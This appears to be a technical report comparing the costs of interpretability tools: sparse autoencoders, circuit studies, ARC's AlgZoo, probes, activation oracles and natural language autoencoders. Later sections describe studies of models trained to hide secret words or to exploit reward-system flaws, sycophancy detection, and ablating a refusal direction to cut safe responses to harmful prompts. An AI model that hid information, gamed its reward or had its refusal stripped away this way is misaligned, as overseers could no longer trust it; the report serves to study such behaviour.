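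The ceiling applies only to dictionaries with 32 active features per token. Koriagin and colleagues also trained a JumpReLU SAE, which keeps every feature above a learned threshold, so the number of active features can vary. It had about 100 active features per token and explained 0.763 of the variance, slightly more than the ceiling, with only 32k features in the dictionary. A more complete description of an activation is therefore possible, but it requires reading about three times as many features per token.

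The savings in storage also shrink as dictionaries grow. Koriagin and colleagues looked for the smallest stored set of activations that came within 0.005 of the best explained variance. For 1.28 billion training tokens, a dictionary of 16k features needed between 20 and 40 million activations, which cut storage by a factor of 32 to 64. With 128k features, it needed between 160 and 320 million, which cut storage by a factor of only 4 to 8. The required set roughly doubled each time the dictionary did. If that continued, a dictionary of 16 million features would need 20 to 40 billion activations, about as many as Gao and colleagues used in total. This is a long extrapolation from a different model, but it suggests that reusing activations would help least with the largest dictionaries.

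### Whether more slots mean more concepts

These formulas describe error, which isn't the same as the number of concepts found. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied the difference with a simple model. They treat each of the SAE's features as a slot and ask how training divides the slots among the true features of the network. If true feature *i* is active on a fraction *pᵢ* of tokens and gets *nᵢ* slots, training minimizes

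Σ *pᵢ Lᵢ*(*nᵢ*), with Σ *nᵢ* fixed,

where *Lᵢ* is the error left on that feature. If every feature is a single direction, one slot is enough for each. The SAE then learns features in order of frequency, and a dictionary with twice as many slots finds twice as many features.

Some features may instead be manifolds, shapes that take up several dimensions. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points on a circle. An SAE can cover a circle with a few directions, but it can also use dozens, each for a small arc, and keep reducing the error slightly. If the circle is common enough, adding these directions can reduce the error more than learning a new, rare feature.

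Suppose feature frequencies fall with rank as *i*^−(1+α), and the error on each feature falls as *n*^−β, where *n* is the number of slots given to that feature. If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to the total number of slots, *N*. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, having ten times as many slots yields five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million slots found just 3 million features, though its reconstruction error would still have fallen smoothly as it grew.

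Nobody knows whether real dictionaries behave this way. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. Scaling laws for language models suggest, very speculatively, that α is between 0.07 and 0.34, which would put SAEs in the bad regime. Michaud and colleagues also estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often Gemma Scope features fire. But in their model the slope of frequency against rank is −(1 + α), and the slopes they measured were only −0.57 and −0.74. Taken at face value, these slopes would make α negative, which points away from the bad regime.

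The best evidence against the worry comes from the paper's own experiments. Modeling a feature as a hollow sphere unrealistically assumes that it always has the same strength when active. When the strength could vary, SAEs used about two slots per dimension and stopped there. The paper also reports few near-identical directions among live features in the Gemma Scope dictionaries checked, whereas an SAE crowding its slots onto a small manifold should have many.

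### Features too rare to find

An SAE can't learn a feature that never occurs in its training data. If a feature is active on a fraction *p* of tokens, and *U* tokens are independent draws, the chance that none of them contains it is

(1 − *p*)^*U* ≈ e^(−*pU*).

Koriagin and colleagues use this formula to explain why a small stored set gives worse results. The table shows its results for four amounts of data: the smallest sufficient sets they found for 16k and 128k features, and the amounts used in a typical Gemma Scope run and in the GPT-4 run.

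| Feature active on one token in | 20 million tokens | 160 million | 8 billion | 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 14% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 100 million | 82% | 20% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 billion | 98% | 85% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| 10 billion | 99.8% | 98% | 45% | 2% |

Training on the 160-million set brought explained variance close to its best value, but the set would probably contain no example of a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens. Such a feature contributes almost nothing to average explained variance, so a team that uses this score to choose its training set may lose rare features without noticing.

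The percentages are also too optimistic, because tokens aren't independent. A rare topic tends to take up many tokens in a few documents. A feature that occurs on one token in a billion appears eight times on average in 8 billion tokens. But if its occurrences come in documents with 20 each, the expected number of such documents is only 0.4, and the chance of missing the feature rises from 0.03% to 67%. Even a feature that does occur eight times may be too rare to learn, because training has to find its direction from eight examples and more common features compete with it for a place in the dictionary.

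Contrastive reading doesn't have this problem, because the researcher writes the examples and can put the concept in half of them. A concept that appears once in ten billion tokens of ordinary text takes her no more work than a common one, provided she has thought of it. A team training an SAE can also add texts about rare topics, but then it has to choose the topics in advance, which dictionary learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

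### What the unexplained part contains

Rare features can account for only a little of the unexplained variance, since each contributes so little. Some of the rest comes from active features outside the top 32, which is why allowing 100 raises the score. Some comes from the encoder's errors in estimating feature strengths. The model may also represent things in ways that a sum of a few directions captures badly. Lieberum and colleagues list the search for truly non-linear features, which they call "dark matter", among the open problems.

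Another possibility is that the unexplained fifth of GPT-4's variance is noise. Gao and colleagues were at first unsure why their formula should include a term that more features can't reduce, but including one improved the fit substantially. They suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise, which no dictionary could compress. The formula doesn't distinguish such noise from structure that an SAE is poorly suited to represent. The unexplained variance hardly matters for safety if it is noise, but it could matter a great deal if it is structure.

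A smaller reconstruction error does not guarantee better features either. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an SAE with infinitely many features and only one active at a time. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a separate feature for each, but researchers would learn nothing from it about how the model organizes information. Real dictionaries have milder versions of this problem. As they get wider, a general feature often splits into several specialized ones, and Lieberum and colleagues say the sparsity penalty may encourage new features for common combinations of old ones, which reduce the error without adding a concept.

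In a related problem, feature absorption, a specific feature fires in place of a more general one on some inputs. A feature for words beginning with S might not fire on "short" because the dictionary has a separate feature for that word. Anyone relying on the general feature would then miss those cases. Koriagin and colleagues found that more varied data doesn't steadily reduce absorption. In the 32k and 64k dictionaries, absorption got worse as the number of distinct activations rose, even though reconstruction improved.

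A feature's label also has to be accurate. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate examples for a few features and found that when a feature fired strongly, the concept in its label was usually present. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present, and a claim about coverage needs that measurement.

Gao and colleagues tried to measure how much of a model the explanations cover. They described each feature of a GPT-2 dictionary by the word patterns that activate it, used those descriptions to predict how strongly it would activate, and fed the reconstruction back into the model. The model predicted text better than it did with explanations based only on pairs of adjacent words. This is a low standard, partly because the method can describe only very simple patterns. For GPT-4, they report that many randomly sampled feature activations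 still don't fit a single meaning well enough.

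## Researcher hours in circuit studies

Researchers can calculate compute from a model's size, but they have no similar formula for the hours they spend explaining a circuit. The evidence on hours comes from individual studies, which differ in how much they were meant to explain.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), one of the best-known early studies, examines how GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The researchers built test sentences from 15 templates, on which the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. They then worked backwards from the output with path patching, which changes what one head sends to a chosen later part of the model and leaves the head's other effects unchanged.

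Each time the researchers found a head that mattered, they looked at where it attended and designed an experiment to test their guess about its role. For example, they suspected three late heads of copying whichever name they attend to. When they simulated each head attending to a single name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Some detect that "John" appears twice, some steer attention away from "John", and some copy the remaining name.

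This explanation leaves out the feed-forward blocks, although the model can't do the task without them. The circuit also failed the team's own hardest tests. The analysis was difficult partly because the model can compensate for disabled heads. When the team disabled the name-copying heads, backup heads that don't normally copy the name began to do so. A head can therefore look unimportant until another is disabled, so testing each head once isn't enough. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) say in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that such analyses have typically taken several researchers a substantial amount of time.

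Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried similar methods on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which is more than 500 times larger. They studied how the model converts the correct answer to a multiple-choice question into that answer's letter. The usual techniques still narrowed the search to a small set of heads and feed-forward blocks. In this case, explaining what the heads represented scaled less well than finding them. The team's best explanation was that the heads track an answer's place in the list, but this only partly accounted for the heads' behaviour when the team replaced the usual letters with random ones.

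### Tracing one prompt at a time

Researchers still have to interpret and test each attribution graph. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that this gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. According to the company's summary, each prompt takes a few hours, even when it is only tens of words long. At three hours per prompt, researchers would spend about twelve hours for each prompt that gives satisfying insight, assuming failed attempts take as long as successful ones.

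Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the graphs don't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. Later work has made some progress on this, but they say it doesn't usually produce simple circuits. They also say that estimates of how features interact across prompts are quite noisy, so researchers need a separate graph for each prompt to get a clean circuit. Researcher hours therefore grow with the number of prompts.

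### Models built to be easier to read

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make circuits simpler by changing the model. They trained small transformers on Python code and, at every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections for a researcher to follow.

The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, software searched for the smallest set of parts that could do the task with every other part frozen at its average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

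The researchers then chose three of the circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about one researcher-day on each. One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, using 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first feed-forward block detect quotation marks and distinguish single from double. An attention head later finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

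Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so the team predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model did make mistakes on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than a good fit on the original task, because the team hadn't used these failures to find the circuit.

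Leo Gao, the paper's first author, compares these results with the GPT-2 circuit in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal essay. He says half a dozen attention channels and neurons can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity, and that the circuits are "often simple enough to fully understand with a day's work".

That day of work doesn't include training the model. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, so the saving in hours comes with a large increase in compute. The one-day figure also comes from circuits chosen for their simplicity. The team was confident about the quotation-mark circuit, reasonably confident about the bracket circuit, and more tentative about one that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. Gao's essay acknowledges that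 explaining a model built for the purpose is different from explaining an existing one, and that randomly chosen neurons are generally far less interpretable than those in the selected circuits.

To apply the method to an existing model, the team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks called bridges that translate activations between the two. They changed the signal for quotation type in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to write the other kind of quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. They don't expect to explain a whole frontier model this way, so they suggest training a sparse counterpart on a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception.

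One commenter on Gao's essay doubts that full understanding is attainable, because answering even one question perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter thinks self-repair like that seen in GPT-2 small makes this hard in practice as well as in theory.

### AlgZoo and the cost of full understanding

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has looked for the largest model that anyone can understand completely. In January 2026 it published *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on a family of models that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

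These are recurrent networks, which read one number *x* at a time and update a short list of numbers *h*:

*h*_new = ReLU(*A h + b x*)

After the last input, the model multiplies *h* by another matrix, *C*, to get a score for each position. With *d* neurons and *n* inputs, *A*, *b* and *C* have *d*² + *d* + *nd* parameters in total.

ARC expects an explanation to provide a calculation that estimates the model's accuracy from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC judges the estimate partly by whether it is at least as accurate as one obtained by running the model on random inputs with the same amount of compute. For full understanding, ARC uses a stricter test called surprise accounting.

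An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the formula

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts the facts an explanation relies on that could have been different. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is, given those facts.

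ARC illustrates this with a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each of the 256 possible inputs, so each output carries one bit of surprise and the total is 256 bits. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes one bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three-quarters of random inputs, which reduces the total to 1 + 256 log₂(4/3) ≈ 107 bits. Matching up the remaining gates takes another 22 bits and shows that the bottom half of the network is the negation of the top half. For any input, one of the two halves must then be TRUE, so the output is no longer surprising and the total is 23 bits.

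ARC considers a model fully understood when the total is as low as the number of bits of optimization used to select the model, which is roughly how precisely training had to set the weights. A higher total suggests that the explanation leaves out some structure.

The smallest model in ARC's case study has two neurons and two inputs, *x₀* and *x₁*. The plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges, and within each wedge the difference between the model's two scores is

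*a₀x₀ − a₁x₁*,

where *a₀* and *a₁* are positive. The model is right whenever this has the same sign as *x₀ − x₁*. In four wedges, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that it does. The other two contain the line *x₀ = x₁*, where the right answer changes, so there the coefficients have to be almost equal. ARC found that they agree to about one part in 2¹¹. This implies an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

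The explanation relies on the signs of all ten weights and on whether each of the four entries of *A* is larger or smaller than 1 in size, which costs 14 bits. Comparing the coefficients in four wedges costs 4 bits, and the two near-equalities cost 11 bits each. The total is

14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits.

ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimization that went into the model, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

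But the method in effect checks every region, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Each new layer can divide all the existing regions, and in a recurrent network each new input adds a layer. If each input only tripled the number of regions, ten inputs would give about 59,000 regions and, at one bit per region, 59,000 bits of surprise. The weights of a 432-parameter model hold fewer than 14,000 bits at 32 bits each, and training can't have used more optimization than the weights can hold. A region-by-region check could therefore be entirely correct and still not count as full understanding. It would also take too much compute to compete with sampling.

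| Neurons | Inputs | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% | fully understood |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | more or less understood |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, using 22 neurons | not fully understood |

For the 32-parameter model, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and its estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. For the 432-parameter model, it looked for features instead. It found two neurons that together track the largest number so far, and three more that compute related maxima, some with one recent input left out. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the model's neurons to those in its hand-built version. It also had no way to account for errors in its approximations. ARC says even matching the efficiency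 of sampling on this model would be a major research breakthrough.

Readers made some progress in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One fitted the activity of four neurons with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The fit explained 99% of the variance, but the reader hadn't yet examined ten of the other neurons. Another reader found that the hidden state moves along a spiral, with its angle recording an input's position, and that a smaller correction distinguishes the largest number from the second-largest. Someone replied asking for an estimate of the model's accuracy that used correlations deduced from the weights. The second reader then showed that the pattern of active neurons is fairly stable after a large input, so many steps can be combined into one linear calculation. This reader thought they were close to an estimate but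 hadn't produced one in the comments.

Descriptions like these would be respectable results in many circuit studies, but they don't meet ARC's goal of explaining the model's performance on all inputs.

ARC now hopes to get such estimates from algorithms instead of from people studying each model. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that this can work for simple feed-forward networks with random weights.

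The algorithm in that paper starts from the statistics of the inputs, such as their means and correlations, and works out how each layer changes them. Training gives real models structure that random weights lack, and the algorithm has to account for it. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind.

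### Handing the work to language models

Language models already do much of the routine labelling. Juang, Paulo and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features* that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is less than a cent per feature with either model.

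Saving researcher hours is only useful if the labels are right. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested labels for single weights. Their software sets a weight to zero and finds the places in a text where the model's predictions change most. A language model then proposes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "inside a quoted word". To score a rule, the software restores the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't. A rule is good if the first restoration recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect, the second recovers at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text.

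Scoring 100 candidates with two runs each takes about 200 passes over the text per weight, but no human inspection. The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights with a rule that passed on the text used to write it, on one new text, and reliably across ten new texts.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
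| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

For Pythia-70m, only about one in thirty of the apparent successes passed the strictest test. Noise may explain some of the failures, because many weights have effects too small to measure well. About a quarter of the weights with large effects in the sparse models passed. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

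The two story models have the same architecture, so the difference between them supports Gao and colleagues' suggestion that a lack of simple parts to describe is holding back automated interpretability. Using a better language model to write the labels wouldn't fix that lack.

Agents go further by designing their own experiments. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, the components of circuits that people had already found and 20 prompts for each task. For each component, the agent proposed several hypotheses, tested them with patching and attention experiments, and repeated this until it settled on an explanation. It used an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. The language model then grouped components with similar roles.

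The agent's explanations often agreed with the human ones in six published circuit analyses, but not consistently. It did about as well as a simpler system that gave the language model a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one pass. So letting the agent design its own experiments didn't reliably improve its explanations, at least by this measure.

The team then found problems with the measure itself. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that correctly disagreed with the published description would have lost marks. Scores could also be too high, because Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorized at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial cues. A newer model might run better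 experiments, but its training data might also include more of the published analyses.

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need human explanations. If two components do the same job, swapping them shouldn't change the model's behaviour much. The check can test at scale whether an agent has grouped components correctly, but they say it doesn't solve all the problems they found.

Automation therefore saves the most time where software can also test the result, as it can for a rule about when a weight matters. Elsewhere, people still have to check the explanations, and there are too many to check them all. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 11.7 million live features. At one minute per label, checking every label would take 195,000 hours, or almost a hundred years of full-time work. Checking a random sample of 400 would take less than seven hours and estimate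 the overall error rate to within about five percentage points. But it wouldn't identify which of the other labels were wrong, so a researcher relying on a particular deception feature would still have to test it herself.

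## Reusable tools against one probe per question

A dictionary costs far more than a probe, but a researcher can use it again for her next question, while a new probe needs new data. It may therefore be fairer to compare one dictionary with all the probes it replaces. Let *F* be the one-time cost of the dictionary, *c*_probe the cost of answering a question with a purpose-built probe, and *c*_lookup the cost of answering it from the dictionary. After *N* questions, the probes have cost *N c*_probe and the dictionary has cost *F + N c*_lookup. The two are equal at

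*N*\* = *F* / (*c*_probe − *c*_lookup).

### How many questions pay for a dictionary

In the running example, a dictionary for one layer took about 28,000 times as much compute as a probe. A lookup that only involves reading feature labels takes almost no compute, so *N*\* is also about 28,000, or 280,000 for dictionaries on all 32 layers. But if the researcher also checks the feature on the probe's 2,000 texts, she has to run both the model and the encoder on all of them. A lookup then takes more compute than a probe, so the dictionary never saves compute, however many questions she asks.

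Counting researcher time changes the answer. Suppose a GPU-hour costs $3 and a researcher's hour costs $100. The dictionary's 62 GPU-hours then cost about $190, and the probe's eight seconds cost less than a cent. Setting up the dictionary's training and checking the result might take two weeks of work, or $8,000. Labelling 131,072 features would add at most about $740 at the prices Juang and colleagues estimated. That makes *F* about $9,000, or 90 researcher hours, so the answer depends on how many hours each lookup saves.

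The dictionary may also have no good feature for the question, in which case the researcher has to build a probe after all. If a good feature exists with probability *q*, the formula becomes

*N*\* = *F* / (*q c*_probe − *c*_lookup).

The last column of the table sets *q* to 40% because Sharkey and colleagues say such features are missing more often than not. The hours are illustrative.

| Hours to build a probe's dataset | Hours to find and check a feature | Break-even if a good feature always exists | Break-even if one exists 40% of the time |
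|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 180 questions | never |
| 8 | 1 | 13 | 41 |
| 8 | 4 | 23 | never |
| 40 | 4 | 3 | 8 |

A dictionary is well worth building if the dataset for each probe would take a week to put together and each lookup takes half a day, but not if each dataset would take an hour.

It is hard to find out how many questions people use dictionaries to answer. Neuronpedia, a free website for interpretability research, hosts more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata. Visitors can search for features and test them on their own text without a GPU, according to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*. These facts don't show how much people use the site. The landing page for Gemma Scope 2, which McDougall and colleagues released, doesn't track downloads, and even a download count wouldn't show how many questions each user answered.

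### Whether a dictionary survives changes to the model

Developers usually make a chat model by training a base model to predict text, then training it further to follow instructions. If this further training always required a new dictionary, *F* would recur often. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* by applying base-model SAEs to chat models. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, replacing a middle layer's activations with the base SAE's copy raised the prediction loss from 1.70 to 1.80. An SAE trained on the chat model raised it to 1.78.

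The base SAE looks worse on explained variance, at 61% compared with 69% for the chat SAE. Both comparisons exclude unusually large activations, fewer than 1% of the total, which the transferred SAE reconstructs very badly. Transfer also worked on a small Qwen model but failed on the first Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much in chat training.

The repair took little compute. Kissane and colleagues trained the Mistral base SAE on 5 million more tokens, using activations from the chat model. It then reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. In the running example, 5 million tokens would take about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, as much as 35 probes. Kissane and colleagues didn't check whether the repaired features were as easy to interpret.

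In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Switching from ordinary text to chats raised unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. So most of the loss came from the change of text, and a team can fix that loss by including chats in the SAE's training data. The Qwen2.5 models lost very little, perhaps because their base versions had already been trained on many conversations.

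But features can change roles even when reconstruction stays good. Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens on which the base and chat activations differed substantially, about one token in seven. Of the features active in either model on those tokens, only 10–50% were active in both. The dictionary still worked because chat training had mostly changed which tokens activated the existing features.

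They then studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B, taking the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts as the chat model's refusal direction. They used prompts of the same two kinds to pick the 64 features that responded most to harm, once with the chat model's activations and once with the base model's. Only five features appeared on both lists. They approximated the refusal direction from each list and removed each approximation from the chat model's activations. Removing the chat-list approximation reduced the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, much as removing the original direction did. Removing the base-list approximation reduced it only to about 70%.

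Anyone who had looked up the harm features in the base model would therefore have had to search again after chat training. The search also needed the same kind of labelled prompts as contrastive reading, which had already found the direction. The lookup saved no work on this question, but it showed that refusal uses features the base model already had.

Some behaviour may also depend on directions that the base model lacks. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, study crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for both the base and chat-tuned versions of a model. They note that earlier work found concepts with no direction in the base model, but their paper is about artifacts that can distort such results.

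A new model family generally needs new dictionaries. Lin and Chanin (2026) list separate SAEs for four sizes of Qwen 3 and three sizes of Qwen 3.5 in their May newsletter, *Natural Language Autoencoders*. Google trained a second full suite when it moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. If people stop using a model after a year or two, its dictionary has to be useful enough in that time to justify training it.

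Teams can save some of the compute needed for replacement. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* describes a linear map that carries an SAE from a small model to a larger one. Starting from the transferred SAE can halve the compute needed for training. Probes can move between models in the same way.

A probe's dataset outlasts both the probe and the dictionary because it is only text. A researcher can run the same 1,000 contrast pairs through a new eight-billion-parameter model and refit the probe in about eight seconds. Probes are therefore better for asking the same question about each new model, while dictionaries are better for asking many new questions about one model.

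### Training one model to answer many questions

Top-down researchers, too, can train a tool once and reuse it for many questions. In *LatentQA*, first posted in December 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained a copy of a language model to answer questions about the original's activations. The copy, which they call a more expressive probe, takes an activation and a question such as "What is the assistant's persona?" and answers in words.

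To make training data, they put an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" before an ordinary request and recorded the model's activations. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the conversations, along with questions and answers about them, for a total of 16,732 examples. In some examples, the team withheld the activations for the instruction, so the decoder (their name for the trained copy) had to detect the pirate persona from the activations for the request alone.

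On average, the decoder identified hidden personas 10.8 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did from the written conversation. On questions about facts, such as an athlete's sport, it beat linear probes by 32.2 points. However, *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from the released code and checkpoint. Anyone building an ordinary probe can also have a language model write the data, which lowers *c*_probe and makes every reusable tool harder to justify.

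In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended the method to about a million examples, adding yes-or-no classification questions and a task in which the oracle predicts the words just before or after an activation. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Ten GPU-hours is about a sixth of what the one-layer SAE in the running example takes, and about as much as 4,500 probes take.

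Using an oracle takes much more compute than using a probe. An eight-billion-parameter oracle needs about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP to read a question and write an answer, if the two total 50 tokens. That is a hundred million times as much as a probe needs to score one token. The difference hardly matters for a few hundred questions, but it rules out using an oracle to check every token a heavily used model produces.

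Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hide something. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original model, so it needed no new training for these variants. Another test used models trained on facts about fictional people. Given activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, oracles for open models got about 14% of the facts right, and an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku got 35%. Most answers were wrong, but there were too few examples of each fact to train a linear probe.

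Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when their confidence is low. An independent test, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, found more problems on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solving ordinary tasks. About half the oracle's answers were too vague to be useful. Others were made up. For a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, one answer described uncertainty about the number of fish in a pond. When asked which number the model was about to give for various sums, the oracle kept answering "10" and "12".

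The same test also covered sycophancy, in which a model gives the answer its user seems to want. The oracle scored between 0.55 and 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe on the same activations scored 0.77, but that score is probably too high because the test used the probe's own training data.

Even a correct answer may come only from nearby text, since oracles learn to reconstruct nearby words from activations and can often answer by reasoning about what they recover. To prevent this, the testers gave the model either a complete problem or one with a key fact missing, then forced it to write identical words at the point where they took the activations. When asked whether information was missing, the oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases. It was better at detecting a small vector that the testers had added to the activations, and did so before the model's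 writing changed. This may explain the good results on models trained to keep secrets, since such training may shift activations in a similar way.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes partial fixes, including better conversations in the training data and activations from several layers. The team's announcement, *Building better activation oracles*, calls the capability gains marginal.

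### Descriptions without a question

An oracle can only answer the questions people ask it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a written description *z*, and the reconstructor turns *z* back into an activation. Training minimizes the average of

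‖*h* − reconstructor(*z*)‖².

This method is an autoencoder that encodes its input as a paragraph of English, where an SAE would use a list of feature strengths. It doesn't fit neatly into either the top-down or the bottom-up program, because the researcher chooses neither a concept nor a set of parts in advance. To keep the text readable, the team first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, which raised explained variance from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8.

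For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, this second stage took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. By the earlier formula, training a 131,072-feature SAE on one layer of that model would take about 170 GPU-hours. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation requires writing five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that covering longer conversations in full is impractical, and that their method can't scale to monitoring a whole training run, though SAEs and linear probes might.

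The descriptions contain many false statements, and more training didn't make them rarer. One description of a text about Korean history cited a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Statements were more reliable when they were about general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens. The team could check only claims about the text, and it is unclear whether claims about what the model is thinking are any more accurate.

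Even so, the descriptions can suggest questions that nobody would have thought to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Long before the model wrote any Russian, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The break-even formula leaves out discoveries like this because the tool didn't replace a probe.

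The team also compared the method with an SAE on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that developers had trained to exploit known flaws in its reward system. An AI agent with access to the descriptions could identify this motive without seeing the training data. An SAE didn't reliably help the agent. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The team had trained both tools on generic text but started the verbalizer from the altered model, so the verbalizer may have inherited knowledge of the flaws. They report good transfer between fine-tuned versions in general but didn't study it carefully.

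### Who bears the one-time cost

For a laboratory that trains large models, *F* is small. Its staff ask many questions about the same few models, and they can retrain a tool whenever a model changes. A public release spreads the cost over more users. By the rule for counting operations used earlier, the first Gemma Scope would take about 45,000 GPU-hours of compute, or $135,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. If each lookup saved someone seven hours, about 190 lookups worldwide would cover the compute cost, but not staff time or storage.

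*F* is zero for a small group that uses a released tool, so the group should try a lookup first whenever *q c*_probe exceeds *c*_lookup. A demo of *Activation Oracles* runs on a free GPU, and as of May 2026 Lin and Chanin offered free natural language autoencoders for two open models. Their service allowed 120 requests an hour, each of up to 16 tokens, so a 10,000-token conversation would take more than five hours.

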